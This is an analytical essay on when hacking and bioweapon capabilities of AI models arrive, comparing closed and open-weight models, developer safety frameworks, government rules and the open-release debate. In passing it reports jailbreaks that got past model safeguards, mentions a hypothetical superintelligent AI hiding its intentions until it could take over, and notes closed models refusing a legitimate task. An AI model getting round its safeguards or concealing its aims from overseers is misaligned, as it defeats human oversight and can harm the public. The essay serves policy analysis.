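The closed model had shown a similar ability first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built 8 working exploits without help. It also built 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The Firefox result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's six out of six, because Epoch AI's model could try any published fix, while Anthropic counted a failure for every fix that didn't lead to an exploit. If each fix had a 44% chance of leading to an exploit and the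 chances were independent, five fixes would produce at least one exploit about 95% of the time (1 − 0.56⁵). Anthropic's exploits also ran the attacker's code, whereas Epoch AI's exploits read files.

Partners in Project Glasswing used their head start to find flaws, but because of the patch gap, every repair they publish can become a clue for someone with GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview had already examined Firefox, for example, yet attackers with an open model could still have broken into every version in the test. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them and to release updates faster. A few software makers could make those changes quickly, but it is harder to get organisations to install updates sooner.

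### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, so many serious flaws and attacks became public that some security specialists began calling the month "Black October". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes the largest case. On 20 October the maintainers of PHP announced an emergency update to fix two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install the fixes at once or go offline until they could, and several European governments took sites down.

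The announcement gave defenders 18 hours' notice of the update. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw more than 12 hours before the update was due, and that others then used AI to work out the exploit. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. These figures don't show how many succeeded.

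Black October came less than two months after the open release of GLM-5.3, but defenders using closed models had found most of the flaws that made the news. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups discovered the PHP flaws independently. The company Calif used OpenAI's leading models through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and Wiz, which belongs to Google, used in-house models. In the same period Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, and the Center for AI Safety says that people apparently found many of them with Claude. Black October was therefore largely the result of vetted access working as intended, though users struggled to install so many fixes at once.

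The reported attacks are harder to attribute to a particular model. Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker who used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The Center for AI Safety's account doesn't name the model behind either campaign. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that directs a model, so an open-source agent can run on a closed model. That attack also came to light before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so they can't have contributed to it. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions another attack that people online counted as part of Black October. Intruders had tampered with a backup program's update servers between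 April and July, so GLM-5.3's weights can't have contributed to that attack either.

The lack of a confirmed link between open models and attacks is weak evidence that attackers aren't using these models, since nobody monitors downloaded copies and victims can seldom tell which model wrote an exploit. Public evidence will therefore tend to show misuse of closed models, even if attackers use open models in more attacks.

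Experts also disagree about how much harm to expect. In Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, seven specialists agreed that defenders have less time than before but were split on whether a wave of successful attacks would follow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used file transfer tool curl, argued that AI tends to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports much gloomier views. Sam Altman no longer thought that people could fix all the flaws, and Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, expected that there would be too little time to repair critical infrastructure.

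The 143-day window wasn't long enough to find and fix two critical flaws in PHP, which most websites use. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that an attack of this kind was possible, but nobody had made one work. PHP's maintainers announced the flaws 53 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. During those 53 days, anyone could download the model and use it to look for the flaws, though whether it could have found them is unknown.

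### The counterpart in biology

The warning for biological weapons has a fairly clear beginning but no agreed end. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent on 17 July. Neither company said it had proved the danger. These dates mark when the companies stopped being confident of safety, which is an earlier and vaguer event than Mythos Preview building an exploit that demonstrably worked.

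There seems to be no published measurement of when an open-weight model reached the same level, but earlier findings allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss suggest that open models hadn't caught up by 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4's release, if OpenAI's High level is close to the one that worried Anthropic. SaferAI later put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models that are about a year newer than Opus 4. GLM-5.2 had therefore probably passed Opus 4 on such tests by the time it was released on 16 June 2026, 390 days after Opus 4.

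The warning for biology therefore lasted between two and a half and thirteen months, and it may have ended in late 2025 without anyone recording the date. Even this range is based on written tests. Finding out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen would take a supervised laboratory trial, and nobody seems to have published one with an open-weight model. If laboratory work needs skills that no model can supply in text, the capability may not have arrived in any model yet.

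Amodei said that Anthropic had blocked suspected attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos*. Anyone Anthropic turns away can still download GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

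## Which comparison do developers, evaluators and governments act on?

Developers, evaluators and governments seldom say when they consider a capability to have arrived, but their rules and warnings imply a date. These dates range from before a model finishes training to after an attack.

### When a developer's own rules take effect

Anthropic and OpenAI both judge a model in two steps. They first ask what it can do without safeguards, which decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Then they ask whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. Under these rules, a closed model can count as dangerous long before anyone can misuse it.

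The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts who could design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, especially AI research.

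None of the four is about hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability, and it hasn't recorded adding or dropping a hacking threshold since then, so it apparently made that decision outside the policy's table. It was free to do so, but outsiders can't use the policy to predict when Anthropic will restrict another model for the same reason.

For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic's duty to publish depends on release. It promises to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that stays inside the company, it promises one only if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, and then within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. Its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, cover internal models on the same terms. Anthropic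 would therefore not have to publish anything about an internal model just because it was far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens or building exploits. But such a model might well raise the other risks too, since one that can break into computers could also tamper with its developer's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release,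 and must stop developing the model until it has specified them.

The Critical level first mattered on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that summer the company monitored every use of Astra with tools, paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and let work on Astra continue only where it met stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that many of these workloads were still on hold. Whether this amounted to the halt set out in the framework is arguable, because some of the work went on while OpenAI was still putting the stricter standards in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical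 rating on 1 September, based on what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

A threshold gives a date only if someone can tell when a model crosses it. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will decide that. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with taking internal use seriously but criticises it for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

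OpenAI has been moving its safety duties earlier in development. In July it dissolved the team responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and then began rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and release, and a model has to pass one to reach the next stage. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company has also called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. Such a rule would take effect before the capability exists, so it depends on good forecasts. GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits grew faster than Z.ai expected, so a developer acting in good faith could still cross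 a threshold before demonstrating safeguards.

Both companies use fixed baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the best AI of 2023. The thresholds therefore don't rise when an open-weight model offers the same help, but this also means that crossing one doesn't show whether the company's safeguards still keep misusers from getting that help.

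Anthropic uses what it calls marginal risk analysis to argue that its own models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead with a model, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The arrival of a capability in open-weight models can thus give Anthropic a reason to go ahead with a model it would otherwise hold back.

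One of Anthropic's commitments depends on its lead over competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy went further, because the company promised to pause whenever it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. To apply the new commitment, Anthropic has to know what its rivals have in-house, and it concedes that it often won't.

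### Ability alone, or ability and safeguards

Government evaluators usually date a capability's arrival by what models are able to do. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight model would match it between 7 September and 7 November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, ten days before the start of that range.

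An evaluator can also compare an open model with the closed models on sale at its release. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5 (late January) with Opus 4.5 (late November) and GPT-5.2 (mid-December). Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. This comparison shows a buyer how good the open model is, but it measures the lag only for skills on which the models perform equally well.

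Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objects to judging models by capability alone. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," he told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reports. He means that a model's safeguards matter as much as its capability.

Taking safeguards into account can change which model is most dangerous. Suppose a closed model would succeed at 60% of a set of harmful tasks, but its safeguards stop a particular misuser 95% of the time. That misuser gets a useful result on 3% of the tasks. An open-weight model that would succeed at only 40%, with its refusals removed, gives the same person 40%. A second closed model would succeed at 50% but stop the misuser only 10% of the time, so it gives them 45% and is the most dangerous of the three. On SaferAI's view, a capability can therefore arrive through a closed model. FAR.AI's cheap universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 suggest that this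 case is realistic.

The weakness of SaferAI's measure is that it depends on who the misuser is and how the evaluator tests the safeguards. If an evaluator leaves an open model's refusals in place, thorough refusal training makes the model look safe. AISI's simpler comparison avoids that error, but it can't show that some misusers get a capability earlier from a service with weak safeguards.

### What open-weight developers measure a release against

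Developers of open-weight models have made at least three comparisons. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models when it advertised the model's scores, though it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the best existing open models and with a fixed capability level of its own. Moonshot says its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability.

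Moonshot's aim could have allowed the open release of a model as skilled as Mythos Preview from 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, when most defenders had not yet begun to prepare. Moonshot also can't know what capabilities its rivals have but haven't announced, so in practice it has to compare its models with the most capable ones that others have made public.

OpenAI's comparison with open models is stricter, but it fails as soon as one capable developer ignores it, since that developer's model becomes the new standard for the others. Özcan and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. They found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. They cited Meta as an example of weak practice because it had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment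 against its own safety framework. They propose that developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

### What governments have responded to

On 23 June 2026, *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The alliance expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks within months and called for a response from the whole of society. It was probably forecasting when attackers would have such models, since Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, which had serious hacking ability, 77 days earlier. GLM-5.3's weights came out 66 days after the warning, so the forecast was good, but "months" is too vague for a hospital to plan around.

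Officials review certain closed frontier models for hacking risk under a voluntary White House framework. According to The Next Web, the framework reportedly didn't cover open models when GLM-5.2 came out. The US government's strongest action so far also concerned a closed model. In June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a reported bypass of the model's safeguards. CAISI tests open-weight models, but developers have no duty to act on the results. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised a proposed bill in August for the same imbalance, arguing that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open.

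In October, China's government proposed export controls that depend on the type of technology and involve no comparison with foreign models. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The Indian Express reports that the draft, then open for public comment, cites the risk to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Whether the controls would stop a release like GLM-5.3 depends on whether officials treat publishing weights as an export and count a general model that is good at finding flaws as a tool for finding them. Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot weakened or withheld models around that time, which suggests that Chinese companies think the rules might apply to them.

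The EU's approach is the only one of these that clearly applies to open-weight models before they are released. According to Özcan and colleagues, its voluntary Code of Practice recommends that developers of all general-purpose models take core safety measures before release. Because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy, it recommends that open-weight developers concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and telling users about the risks.

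In the invented example from earlier, these dates are spread over eight months. A closed developer's model has the capability in month 0. Vetted defenders get it in month 2 and the public in month 4. A skilled group defeats the safeguards in month 5, and another developer publishes a matching open-weight model in month 8. The table assumes that each rule applies to the developer in question.

| Rule, view or warning | What it responds to | Month | What it would miss |
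|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | The capability inside OpenAI | 0 | The same capability at another company |
| Moonshot's aim | Another developer showing the capability | 2 | The time defenders need afterwards |
| Anthropic's analysis of weapons risk | Public release | 4 | Internal and vetted use |
| White House review | Release of a closed model | about 4 | The open-weight model |
| SaferAI's view | A capable model with weak safeguards | 5 or 8, depending on the misuser | How long defenders have known |
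| China's draft controls | Export of the technology | 8, if publishing weights counts | Misuse inside China, and foreign models |
| Five Eyes warning | A forecast of attackers' access | before 8 | The exact month |

### The dispute over open release

Defenders of open models focus on who the models help. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The open model GLM-5.2 had recently helped his company with a task that closed models had refused, and *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, emphasises this contrast. The Indian Express reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

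Objections to restricted access concern the concentration of power as well as hacking. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that keeping out malicious actors may be part of the solution, but that the current restrictions are excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that a variety of models could make power less concentrated. Artzi also points out that companies supporting open models have commercial motives. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models, and Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

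Another argument is that society can wait and see. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, separates dangers that people must act on before they appear from those they can deal with afterwards. He puts a takeover by a superintelligent AI in the first group, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He puts criminals who hack people with open models in the second. The damage might run to billions of dollars, but it would be visible, and society would survive it and could then respond. This argument is reasonable for ransomware but much weaker for a pathogen, because the first visible harm could be an epidemic.

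Critics reply that the usual protections all depend on the developer holding the weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, makes this point about an essay by Amodei, arguing that open models would probably undermine most or all of the defences he proposes. The post still calls open models an important public good.

Papadatos thinks Delangue's claim about defence is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main reason is that ransomware gangs adapt faster than hospitals. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence of safety, because people may discover that an open model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone misuses it.

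### Which arguments depend on the comparison

Delangue's argument depends on what else the defender could use. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face a great deal because Hugging Face had no usable closed model, but it would have done little for a Project Glasswing partner that already had Mythos Preview. Open releases help defenders most where few have vetted access to closed models or where safeguards are clumsy, and they help less as closed developers fix those problems.

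Lambert's argument depends on the delay before open models catch up. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called it a "total blessing" that open models reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after it is available inside a closed developer. For Mythos Preview's skill at exploits, the delay reaches about six months only if one counts from the model's first use inside Anthropic. Lambert's wording implies that count, so his range just about holds, but defenders outside the company could not use the first weeks to prepare.

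Lambert's later claim, that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, has a bigger problem. He based it on the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release, but by then Anthropic's partners had spent months searching for flaws with an equally good model. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers and most defenders would have started on the same day, so those weeks can't show what a leak would have done. Maintainers seem to have fixed only a small part of what the partners found, though, so the head start may not have changed the outcome much.

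After the rush of critical flaws in October, Lambert wrote that he was nervous about his position and stressed that he is not a security expert. He conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, including Mowshowitz, who had written in April that Mythos in attackers' hands would bring chaos. Lambert still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had called the same prospect "an actual disaster". He also still believed that open models help keep a balance. To him, the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, and the chaos had so far reached only companies that run large digital products. He would clearly see failing public infrastructure differently.

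October is a poor test of that view, too, since most of the flaws that made the news came from defenders with closed models.

Critics are right that nobody can recall released weights, whichever date one chooses for a capability's arrival. How much this matters for a particular model depends on which open models already exist. The first open model with a capability makes a permanent change, but a second one of the same strength and cost takes little more away from defenders. Critics should therefore worry most about models that advance what is openly available, which is the comparison OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

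The case for delaying open releases also depends on how quickly defenders can protect themselves. Suppose they take two years on average, with times that are exponentially distributed. About 18% of them would be ready after 143 days and 39% after a year. If they take three months on average, 79% would be ready after 143 days. Slower defenders need a longer delay before most of them are protected, so Papadatos's hospitals would need either a delay far longer than any open-weight developer has offered or help from the companies that supply their software.

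Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on the gap in ability between closed and open models rather than on having time to prepare. In a reply that the February post quotes, he imagines that a minor developer might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, a lag of 11 to 22 months. By then, he expects, closed models would be so much stronger that governments could find and stop anyone who misused the open one. A short lag wouldn't refute this argument if progress were fast enough. The post objects that his plan would require surveillance of open-model users around the world, which few AI leaders publicly support, and that closed models aren't nearly far enough ahead today. The second objection is strong for now, because even Mythos 5.1's large lead over GLM-5.3 doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed its updates.

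Lambert expects governments to react to harm. In a September comment on Interconnects, a reader quoted his prediction that severe restrictions on stronger open models would follow if someone deliberately used an open model to hack a company. The reader thought such attacks were already happening, and that the damage was limited only because open models were weaker than Mythos or Astra. By then, GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Because attacks are hard to trace to a model, a government that waits for a confirmed case could respond long after the first attack.
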